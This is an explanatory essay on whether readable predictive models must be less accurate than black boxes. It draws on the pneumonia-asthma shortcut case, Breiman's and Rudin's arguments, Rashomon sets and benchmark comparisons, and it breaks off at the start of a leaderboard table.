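# Accuracy, transparency and models that are right for the wrong reasons

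## Accuracy, transparency and the pneumonia study

A predictive model is a formula or program that uses facts about a case to estimate something its user does not know, such as whether a patient will die or a borrower will repay. In machine learning, a computer builds the model from past cases with known outcomes. People choosing between models usually compare how often each is right, but they may also care whether anyone can follow how a model reaches its answers. Many researchers think these aims conflict, because the most accurate kinds of model tend to be the hardest to understand.

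If accuracy and transparency do conflict, how much accuracy do we lose by choosing a transparent model? The importance of that loss depends on what a good test score can hide. A model can do well on test data through a shortcut, a pattern that fits those data but fails where people mean to use the model. Transparency is more valuable if such faults are common and if looking inside the model exposes them. Both issues came up in a medical project in the 1990s.

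### The project and its scores

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) put the cost of a typical American hospital case at $7,517 in 1994 and that of a home-treated case at $421 at most. The project's larger dataset covered 14,199 adults whom 78 hospitals had admitted with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. It held 46 facts about each patient, including age, blood pressure and any history of asthma, and it recorded whether the patient died, as about 11% did.

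Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight kinds of model on these data. They picked 9,847 patients at random for training, in which a computer adjusts a model to fit the known outcomes. They then counted each model's errors on the other 4,352 patients. Keeping these patients out of training guards against a model that has merely memorised its training cases.

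Accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of cases a model gets right, and here it was a poor guide. Of the 4,352 test patients, 451 died, so a model that called everybody low-risk would have been right 89.6% of the time. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used a rule learner, a program that builds a model out of if-then statements. Their most accurate set of rules was right 89.9% of the time, but it labelled 422 of the 451 patients who died as low-risk. The clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the "low-risk" group to die. A set of rules that met this standard was right only 44.6% of the time, because it put many eventual survivors in the high-risk group.

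Later comparisons therefore use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The project's best-known numbers are the AUCs on one dataset, 0.86 for a neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports them in its history of the project. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of small computing units with far more weights, so it can represent more complicated relationships.

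I think the rest of the scores suggest that a simple model loses less accuracy than the gap of 0.09 implies.

The figures match the project's smaller dataset of 2,287 patients, where the models predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death, a severe complication, or intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure. On those data, Cooper and colleagues (2005) report that logistic regression's score fell from 0.828 with 1,200 training cases to 0.774 with 1,601, and they suspect their method of selecting variables was the cause. The rule learner scored 0.851 with 35 rules, which was not statistically significantly different from the network's 0.863. On the larger dataset, the network led logistic regression by only about 0.02. In the 1997 comparison, which used a different measure, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Distinguishing the other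 models from logistic regression would have required, on average, about 450,000 test cases.

### The asthma rule

On one of the two datasets, the rule learner produced an unexpected rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so the team asked its clinicians about the rule. According to Caruana and colleagues, the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

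The problem was how the team planned to use the model. A model fitted to these records estimates an asthmatic's risk of dying *given the care asthmatics normally get*, but a doctor deciding on admission needs to know the patient's risk if sent home. A doctor who followed a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would treat them at home, and so take away the care that had made their risk low.

Cooper and colleagues (1997) had stated the assumption that fails here. Their data covered only hospital patients, so they had to assume that anyone very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They would have liked data from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but that would have been unethical.

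The held-out test did not expose the error because its patients came from the same hospitals. The asthmatics among them had also received intensive care and mostly survived, so a model that classified them as low-risk scored well. Adding more test patients from the same source would have shown the same pattern.

Whether the model is correct depends on the decision it is used for, and the pattern might be exactly right for another user. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, gives the example of an insurer that wants to forecast deaths to set prices and reserves. A model that includes the asthma effect will forecast better, because asthmatics will go on getting fast treatment regardless of the insurer's forecast.

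The story calls for some caution because it comes from participants looking back after about twenty years, and the 1997 paper lists asthma among its inputs without discussing the rule. The 2015 account gives the intensive-care explanation as fact, but in 2017 Caruana reports that the doctors thought it *probably* true, and adds that asthmatics may also notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. The association has been found in other records too. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found the odds of death 27% lower among hospitalised patients with asthma than among those without, though this does not establish the cause in either illness.

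### Why the team set the network aside

The network had the best scores, but the team decided against using it on patients. The rule learner had found the asthma pattern, so the network, trained on the same data, had almost certainly learned it too. The team could have repaired that one fault by retraining the network without asthmatics, removing the asthma input, or relabelling asthmatics as deaths in the training data. Caruana and colleagues say they rejected the network because of the faults nobody had found. The rule learner had exposed the asthma pattern by chance, and nothing would expose the others. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network that had picked up their better survival would advise sending them home.

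The logistic regression model also contained the asthma pattern, as a negative weight on the asthma input. Anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number. The team went ahead with this kind of model.

The network was a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow. Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes* says a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for a human to understand or because it is proprietary. The pneumonia network was too complicated. For the smaller dataset, the team averaged ten networks with 15,104 weights each. Even a very simple model can be a black box if it is kept secret, such as a ten-line scoring formula that a vendor refuses to publish.

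In *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc and Germain (2024) argue that how interpretable a model is depends on how well a given person can understand its decision process by considering the model alone. They object to assigning a fixed degree of interpretability to a whole type of model, and the pneumonia rules support their objection. A doctor can read any single rule, but the rule sets for the larger dataset contained between 90 and 427 rules, and few doctors could work out what 400 weighted rules together imply about a patient.

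Another route to transparency is to leave the black box unchanged and explain its outputs after training. This kind of post-hoc explanation is often a simpler model that approximates the original, so it can be wrong about why the original gave its output.

Turning down the network may have had a financial cost. Cooper and colleagues (2005) found that, at one cut-off, the network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, and five of those 394 had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent home 280, also with five dire outcomes. They estimated that a similar reduction in admissions across American emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year, and concluded that even small gains in prediction are worth pursuing. But that estimate compares the network with ordinary practice, and a readable model with nearly the same AUC might have achieved much of the saving. The estimate also depends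 on the assumption, which the asthma rule had put in doubt, that 132 hospitalized patients whom the network would have sent home would have done equally well there.

### The 2015 re-analysis

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data on the 14,199 patients, using the same 46 inputs and the same split into training and test cases. They used a generalized additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds the curves up, and a version that also includes some pairs of inputs. For comparison, they trained random forests, which average many decision trees, and LogitBoost, which adds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. They repeated the comparison on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

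| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, 30-day readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs came first on pneumonia and nearly tied with LogitBoost on readmission. The pneumonia differences are small. The test set had 451 deaths, so the standard error of each AUC is roughly 0.01, although the differences are somewhat more certain than that suggests because every model was scored on the same patients. It is safer to conclude that the readable model lost no accuracy than that it was the most accurate. The comparison does not include a neural network, but Caruana says elsewhere that the new model is as accurate as the best networks the team trained on these data in the 1990s.

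The model with pairs has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log odds. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one input, such as age, into a number of points, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

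A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to −2.197 points. In the pneumonia model, an age of 86 adds about 0.35, which gives −1.847, or a risk of 13.6% if all other terms are zero. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises the total to at least about −0.85 and the risk to at least about 30%. Every step is visible, and a doctor who doubts the age effect can look at the age curve.

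Much of the additive model's gain over logistic regression seems to come from its curves, which can bend to fit the data. The logistic regression used age bands and similar ranges that medical experts had drawn up. When the researchers gave the additive model with pairs those same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which was most of its lead. The pairs of features contribute less. The procedure fits the single-feature curves first, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and in this study it kept ten. One of them combines age and cancer, and shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients. A reader can inspect each pair as a heat map.

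The asthma pattern appeared again as a graph with two values, and the value for asthmatics was below zero. Someone editing the model can set the term to zero, so that asthma has no direct effect on the prediction, or redraw the graph so that asthma adds risk. Because every term averages zero over the training patients, removing one does not bias the predictions up or down. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how researchers, with a physician on their team, edited the same pneumonia model to reset asthmatics to average risk.

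Caruana advises against deleting the asthma column from the data and retraining the model. Other inputs, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, overlap with asthma, and their curves could shift to include part of its effect, which would make the pattern harder to find.

The graphs also exposed faults that the 1990s team had not known about. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. The researchers suspect that, as with asthma, these patients received faster and more aggressive care. This supports the team's old fear about hidden faults, but nobody reports having checked the neural network for these ones, so their presence there remains an inference. The heart-rate curve revealed a problem in the records. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the database stored both normal and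 missing values as zero, leaving no patient with a recorded value in that range.

Even these models are not always easy to read. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could go through in an afternoon. The readmission model has more than 4,000, so the researchers showed only the handful that mattered most for each of three patients. A clear graph can still be hard to interpret. Predicted risk jumps at around age 67 and again at around 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and the second might reflect how doctors treat the very old or be an accident of the fit. *GAM Changer* (2021) shows users smoothing the later jump into a gradual rise between 81 and 87 to match what doctors expect, but notes that finding the true effect of age would take further causal study. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) likewise notes that the plots show exactly how a model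 makes its predictions, but not why it learned those curves or what would happen if a doctor intervened.

Editing the asthma term therefore requires medical judgement. The records contain no asthmatics whom doctors sent home, so we cannot work out the right number of points from them. We cannot work it out from the held-out test either, because asthmatics in the test set died less often. A model that adds risk for asthma will probably score slightly worse on them, even if it is safer to use for admissions.

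## Why transparency might cost accuracy, and why it might not

On the pneumonia data, a readable model scored as well as the black boxes. People who expect transparency to reduce accuracy elsewhere often rely on a general argument that needs no data. They reason that people can follow a model only if its form is limited, perhaps to a dozen rules or to one curve per input, which excludes some models. Because a search among fewer models cannot find a better one than a search among all of them, they conclude that transparency reduces accuracy.

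The step about searching is a piece of mathematics. Let F₁ be a restricted class of models, such as logistic regressions, and let F₂ be a wider class that contains all of F₁, such as additive models, whose curves may be straight lines. Let L̂(f) be the share of training cases that a model f gets wrong. Then

min L̂(f) over F₂ ≤ min L̂(f) over F₁

The best model in F₁ also belongs to F₂, so the best model in F₂ can at worst tie with it.

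The inequality is true, but it isn't enough to show that transparency reduces accuracy. The two sides can be equal, and the proof doesn't establish how far apart they are when they differ. The inequality also covers only the training cases, and users care about new ones.

A flexible model can do better than a simple one on training data but worse on new data, as an invented example shows. Suppose a blood test shows with certainty whether a patient has a disease, but clerks record the wrong outcome for a random 20% of patients. The predictions of a one-rule model based on the blood test will differ from 20% of the training records and 20% of new ones. A more flexible model memorises the training records and predicts for each new patient the recorded outcome of the most similar old patient, who has the same blood test result. Its predictions match every training record. They differ from a new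 record whenever the clerks made a mistake in exactly one of the two patients' records, which happens 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

If we could score every model on all the cases it will ever be used on, the best model in F₂ would again be at least as good as the best in F₁. But an analyst has only a sample, and picks the model that scores best on it. With plenty of data, that model will be close to the best in its class and any real advantage of the wider class will show, but with less data the model picked from the narrower class can do better on new cases.

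### Breiman's dilemma

The best-known statement of the trade-off comes from Breiman (2001), a statistician who worked on both decision trees and random forests. He wrote that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He had once used a tree to show a group of Colorado judges why criminal cases took so long to reach sentencing. One branch separated out a slow district, and he heard a judge say he had always known the people there were dragging their feet. Nobody could have picked out that district by looking at the votes of a forest of 100 trees.

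Breiman supported the grades with a comparison on ten datasets. These are five of them:

| Task | Forest, test error | Single tree, test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Glass types | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |

The forest was more accurate on all ten datasets. The margin was about one percentage point on diabetes and eleven on the digits, where the inputs were the brightness values of 256 pixels.

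These results show that forests beat the trees Breiman grew, which is a narrower finding than his general claim. He grew them with CART, a 1984 program that adds one split at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that moment. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, complains that such methods may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, add that CART rarely finds a tree close to the best available one, even when researchers rerun it many times on different parts of the data. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from a poor search for trees. Breiman's table also omits other kinds of readable model, such as additive models.

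His advice was to go for accuracy first and try to understand the model afterwards. Fifteen years later, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, included a chart of the trade-off in a call for proposals on explainable AI. Rudin reprints the chart and points out that nobody had plotted it from data. Its axes have no units. It is also unclear which methods anyone would run to produce such a curve, and she asks whether it would be fair to compare a tree program from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. Cutting pieces off a complicated model until it gets worse can produce a smooth trade-off, but analysts looking for a good simple model don't work that way. The chart shows what the agency believed in 2016, but it is little evidence that the trade-off exists.

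### Rudin's case

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table with columns for age, debt and number of missed payments. Deciding what to measure is much of the work, and people do it before training starts. She writes that once analysts have prepared such data well, there is often no significant difference in performance between neural networks or forests and much simpler models. Changing one method's settings can affect its score more than switching to another method.

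She suspects that published comparisons exaggerate the differences. Reviewers tend to reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than competing methods. This is plausible, but people who publish new interpretable methods have the same incentive, so it is no reason to trust their comparisons more.

Her more original point is that readable models can help analysts correct their data. Benchmarks compare algorithms on a fixed dataset, but on a real project an analyst can notice something odd in a model, correct the data and train again. The flat heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model, for example, showed that the database stored missing values as zeros, and an analyst can only notice that kind of thing in a readable model. If such corrections improve accuracy by more than the choice of algorithm does, a readable model can lead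 to better predictions.

Rudin saw this happen on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The team had free-text repair tickets, cable accounting records going back to the 1890s, and results from a new programme of manhole inspections. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team improved performance significantly by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, which also exposed false assumptions about how the data had been generated. The team's most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used few inputs.

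This is good evidence that readable models help people repair data. It is weaker evidence that the final model should be readable, because a team could clean its data using a readable model and then train a black box on the cleaned data. Rudin reports that sparse models were still the most accurate at the end, but she gives no figure for the improvement, and she is describing a project she took part in.

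### Rashomon sets

None of this explains why accurate simple models should exist in so many fields. Rudin starts her explanation from an observation Breiman made in the same essay, rather than arguing that nature is simple.

Suppose an analyst has 30 inputs and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. Usually many of the equations have errors within 1% of the lowest, but the analyst would draw different conclusions from them about which inputs matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. He saw it as a warning to statisticians who fit one equation and assume it describes how the world works.

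Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in which inputs they rely on. Rudin and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict default using loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO, and four of them had accuracies between 72.3% and 73.8%. They then scrambled one input at a time to see how much each model relied on it. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the loss of boosted trees by 18% and that of a layered additive model by 1%. Scrambling the share of available credit that a borrower was using raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but did not affect the additive model.

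Rudin argues that if very many models are nearly as accurate as the best one, some of them may be simple. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin revisits both of Breiman's ideas and concludes that, after 25 years of more powerful computers, the conflict he saw between simplicity and accuracy does not hold in general.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea precise. Let F be a class of models and let f̂ be the one with the lowest training loss. For a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

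R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

If L̂ is the error rate and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. If F has 100,000 models and 1,000 of them are in the set, the ratio is 1%.

If the simple models were a random sample of F and the ratio were 1%, 526 of them would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one from the Rashomon set. With a ratio of 0.1%, it would take 5,156 models to have the same chance. This is the intuition behind the argument, but simple models are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial.

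Their more realistic theorem replaces random sampling with two conditions. First, every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within some distance δ of it, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. Second, the loss must be smooth, meaning that moving a distance d from one model to another changes the loss by at most K × d, for some constant K. Many losses used in training are smooth, but a count of errors is not, because a tiny change in a model's score can flip a prediction.

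Suppose we fill the Rashomon set, a region in the space of all models, with as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as will fit. Each ball is centred on a good complex model and also contains a simple model, since there is one within δ of the centre. Because the loss is smooth, the two models have similar losses. There are therefore at least as many good simple models as balls, and a larger region has room for more balls.

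The argument depends largely on the first condition, that a simple, readable model lies close to every good complex one. Suppose the best complex model has a loss of 0.30 and K × δ is 0.01. The simple model close to it then has a loss of at most 0.31, however small the Rashomon set is. A large set contains more simple models to choose from, and one of them may come within a tighter margin than K × δ. But anyone who doubts that readable models can match black boxes will also doubt the first condition.

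Rudin and colleagues defend the condition by noting that shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, and that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree. But that tree may be far too deep to read, so the defence works only where the boosted trees were more complicated than necessary.

The researchers who proved the theorem accept that most of its conditions are hard to check in practice. As an indirect test, they suggest running several very different algorithms on the data. If the scores are similar, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. They also studied growing classes of models, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. On all 52 datasets they tried, the training error of the best model fell at first and then levelled off, while good models became an ever smaller fraction of the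 class. After that point, extra complexity brought very little improvement, even on the training data. The finding covers trees and polynomials, and is weaker evidence about neural networks working on raw images.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

If the argument depends on large Rashomon sets, it matters when they occur. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces them to noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that the inputs cannot predict. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison may depend on whether they happen to find a job. Clerical mistakes add more noise, and estimates of the share of wrong labels in real datasets range from 8.0% to 38.5%.

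Their explanation has four steps. The first is that noise makes measured error rates less certain. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases, flipping a random 20% of the outcomes raises its error rate to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.19. On 1,000 cases, the standard error of the measured rate grows from about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

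As uncertainty increases, a model that does well in training is more likely to have been lucky, so the gap between training and test scores widens. A competent analyst will notice this through cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, scoring on the rest, and repeating with different parts. The analyst will then switch to a simpler class of models because it predicts better. In simulations with CART decision trees on four datasets, the best tree depth fell as noise increased.

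In the last step, the simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio. A deeper tree has more places to split, and most of the extra trees this allows are bad. The researchers confirmed the pattern on 19 datasets with trees and linear models, and proved it for trees under certain assumptions. An even simpler model may then exist among the many good ones, by the packing argument.

Noise also enlarges the set of good models when the analyst changes nothing. On 12 datasets, the researchers flipped up to 25% of the labels and listed every good tree of depth four. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. They also derived an upper limit on how much good models can disagree, which is lower when the best model makes fewer mistakes. If the best model has error e, and a = e + θ, then the distinct sets of predictions that good models make differ from one another, on average, on at most 2a(1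 − a) + 2θ of the cases. With θ = 0.01, the limit is 13% when the best error is 5% and 45% when the best error is 30%.

The evidence for this account is mostly experimental, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. They give an upper limit on how much good models can disagree but no lower limit, so noise allows variety but doesn't guarantee it. The effect should also weaken as datasets grow, because their bound on the gap between training and true error shrinks with the number of cases. An analyst with millions of noisy records may have enough data to support a complicated model. If the account is right, the trade-off should be smallest where outcomes are hard to predict. The results in Breiman's table roughly fit this. The forest had almost no advantage on diabetes, where both methods were wrong about a quarter of the time, but it had a large advantage on glass types, where error rates were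 nearly as high.

We can use the same reasoning to predict where simple models will fail. Rudin and colleagues say that Rashomon sets can be extremely small when a complicated function produces the outcomes without any noise. An existing black box is such a function, so there usually is a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when a simple post-hoc model imitates one.

### Putting a price on simplicity

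Knowing that a good simple model may exist does not produce one. One way to search is to charge the model for its size. For models made of rules, Rudin proposes minimising

error + λ × number of rules

The error is the share of training cases the model gets wrong, and λ is how much extra error the user would accept to have one fewer rule.

Suppose the choice is between a model with 3 rules and 33% error and a model with 12 rules and 31% error.

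| Price per rule | 3 rules, 33% error | 12 rules, 31% error | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36 | 0.31 + 0.12 = 0.43 | 3 rules |
| λ = 0.001 | 0.33 + 0.003 = 0.333 | 0.31 + 0.012 = 0.322 | 12 rules |

The nine extra rules remove two percentage points of error, or about 0.22 points each, so the choice changes when λ passes 0.0022.

Users may set λ above zero to improve accuracy or to make the model easier to read. A small penalty can improve predictions on new cases by reducing how much the model fits noise, and cross-validation can find the value that does this best. A user who wants a shorter model than that value produces has to decide how much accuracy to give up for readability. The two-point lead in the example was measured on training data, so it may shrink or disappear on new cases.

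The formula is not evidence that the trade-off exists. Rudin and colleagues think researchers often treat it as evidence because they write their objectives as trade-offs and then expect to find trade-offs in the models. If a 3-rule model has the same error as a 12-rule one, every positive λ selects the 3-rule model, and the user loses no accuracy.

### Objections

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) give the most direct reply to Rudin in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They argue that for some real-world tasks, a better model is necessarily less explainable. Strictly speaking, this is compatible with Rudin's view that conflict between performance and explainability is not inevitable. They disagree with Rudin about how many tasks involve such a conflict and how much work it takes to find out.

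They object that Rudin's Rashomon argument assumes, without independent reason, that the sets are usually large and that large sets contain simple models. The work on noise partly answers the objection to the first assumption for tables of data about people. The objection to the second still stands, because the theorem assumes that simple models lie close to complex ones.

They also argue that proving the model exists doesn't help anyone find it. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The number of possible rule lists also grows quickly with their length. With 100 possible conditions, there are 970,200 ordered lists of three and about 5 × 10²³ ordered lists of twelve, without counting the choices of what each rule predicts.

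In practice, a program can skip most of these. If it has already found a model that scores 0.36 with λ = 0.01, it can ignore every list of more than 36 rules, because their length penalty alone would exceed 0.36. In under a minute, a program called CORELS used shortcuts like this to find a three-rule model for predicting re-arrest and prove that no other rule list scored better on the penalised objective. On the FICO data, another program took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree with about 72% accuracy, similar to that of the black boxes. Rudin and colleagues say that newer programs can list *all* the good sparse trees for most problems of reasonable size in minutes. They recommend training black boxes first to set a target and then trying to match it with readable models. An analyst who does this will know the size of any shortfall, but not whether it arose because no good simple model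 exists or because the search missed it.

The labour that transparency requires is harder to avoid. Someone has to decide what counts as readable in a given field and build inputs its experts understand. Rudin admits that this can take significant effort and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand before an algorithm helped him. But she argues that, for high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

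Crook and colleagues accept that high stakes justify the expense, but they want a fair comparison. If one team gets six months to refine a readable model, another should get six months to analyse and explain a black box. They therefore add development time to performance and explainability as a third quantity. When time is fixed, there may be a trade-off between performance and explainability, but more time can improve both. This seems right, and it separates labour from lost accuracy, which people often treat as one problem. Most of the labour goes into building the model, whereas a loss of accuracy affects every decision the model makes. A hospital network that will score a million patients can therefore justify far more labour than a clinic that will score two hundred.

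Images and text are the hardest case for Rudin's argument. A pixel's brightness means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Researchers spent decades designing better inputs for such data by hand, but deep networks that learned their own inputs outperformed models that used the hand-designed ones. Crook and colleagues take this as evidence that some useful patterns are too complicated, or too numerous, for anyone to write down. People can recognise a face or a grammatical sentence without being able to explain how, so even an expert may be unable to supply the inputs a simple model would need.

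Rudin replies that readability can take a different form here. She describes networks with an added layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow by adding up how closely its head, throat and feathers resemble those in earlier examples. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. But an ordinary network still converts the pixels into a form the added layer can compare, so a user can see which patches the model matched but not why it counted them as similar.

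This is a weaker kind of transparency than a list of rules or a set of curves provides. Rudin and colleagues restrict their 2024 argument mainly to tables of noisy data, and treat images and text as areas where particular kinds of neural network have a clear advantage.

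## How large the measured gap is

Researchers have compared simple and complicated models on shared datasets for decades, so there are published measurements of the gap. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) asked how much of the achievable improvement a very simple model delivers. He used linear discriminant analysis, which, like logistic regression, uses a weighted sum of the inputs. He compared its error on ten standard datasets with the lowest error he could find in the literature and with the error of always guessing the most common class.

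On one diabetes dataset, always guessing "healthy" is wrong 35.0% of the time, the linear model 22.1% and the best published model 19.8%. The linear model achieves (35.0 − 22.1) / (35.0 − 19.8) = 85% of the best model's reduction in error. That was the lowest of the ten figures, and on two datasets the linear model matched the best result.

Hand doubted that the remaining gains were worth much in practice. The people a bank lends to next year will differ from those in its records, and some of the recorded outcomes are wrong. Either problem can outweigh a lead of one or two percentage points. But his measure understates how far the linear model falls behind. On a dataset of image segments, the linear model achieved 91% of the possible improvement but made about six times as many mistakes as the best model, with an error rate of 8.3% compared with 1.4%.

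Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) conducted a larger test in medicine, collecting 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning from 71 studies of clinical prediction. In the 145 comparisons they judged to be at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero, give or take about 0.03. In the other 137, machine learning's advantage was equivalent to raising an AUC of 0.75 by roughly 0.06. Much of the apparent advantage of machine learning in medicine may therefore have come from poor study design. But they counted single decision trees as machine learning, which probably lowers the average difference, and the typical study had only about 1,250 patients.

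In *The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2022) compared black boxes with comprehensible models on 90 classification datasets. The black boxes were more accurate on 69% of them, usually by a small margin but on a few datasets by a very large one. The average gap is therefore a poor guide to any single dataset, which may be one of the exceptions.

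### A contest among readable models

The methods have improved since most of those comparisons. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested recent readable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 with a numeric target (regression) and 79 with a yes-or-no target (classification). The total is sixteen methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, but four are counted twice because they appear in both lists.

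One of these is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a maintained program for fitting the kind of additive model with pairs that Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia data. Another is symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. The researchers tried up to 50 settings of each method on each dataset and limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six to keep them readable.

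In regression, the methods' scores differed clearly. EBMs ranked first and symbolic regression a close second, though the difference between them was not statistically significant. The next two were an additive model that learns its curves with neural networks and a linear model that includes squares and products of the inputs. Plain linear models were near the bottom. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly. The other methods' scores overlapped too much for the researchers to rank them.

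They also tried to predict the results from a dataset's characteristics, such as its size and how closely a straight line fits it. This worked fairly well for regression. Their predictor accounted for 64% of the variation in how hard a dataset was, and it could usually predict which of two methods would do better and by how much. For classification, it accounted for 28% of the variation in difficulty and rarely helped in choosing between methods, so someone with a classification problem has to try several.

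A program that searches for the best small tree took about a hundred times as long as one that adds splits greedily. Its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate. Rudin complained that Breiman used a poor tree program when he compared trees with forests. A better search seems to make trees easier to read, but these results give little reason to think it would have closed much of the accuracy gap Breiman found.

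Billa and colleagues conclude that modern readable methods can be competitive, but their experiment included no forests, boosted trees or unrestricted neural networks. An EBM could therefore win on all 216 datasets and still be less accurate than every black-box model.

### Readable models on an open leaderboard

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of model in *TabArena*, a public leaderboard for predictions on tables of data. They went through 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. For most models they tried 200 random settings besides the default. They also scored "ensembles", weighted averages of several tuned versions of the same model. The developers of EBMs provided the ranges of settings for their method, which gave the readable models a fair chance.

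TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Each dataset is a match between two models, and the one with the lower error wins. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%.

Elo ratings don't reflect the size of a win. A model that beats another by 0.001 of AUC on ten datasets out of eleven gets the same 400-point lead as one that beats it by 0.1. The leaderboard therefore also reports "improvability", the percentage by which a model's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each dataset, averaged over the datasets. Error is 1 minus the AUC for yes-or-no targets, and the typical distance between predicted and actual values for numerical targets.

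Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce the leaderboard as of October 2026 in *TabAbax*, a report on their own model. The leaderboard had 99 entries, many of them versions of the same model. The last column below roughly converts improvability into error, with the EBM's error set at 100. The EBM's improvability is 20.6%, so the best method has 79.4% of the EBM's error. The best method has 82.9% of LightGBM's error, so LightGBM's error is about 79.4 / 82.9 = 96% of the EBM's.

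| Model | Elo | Improvability | Error (EBM = 100) |
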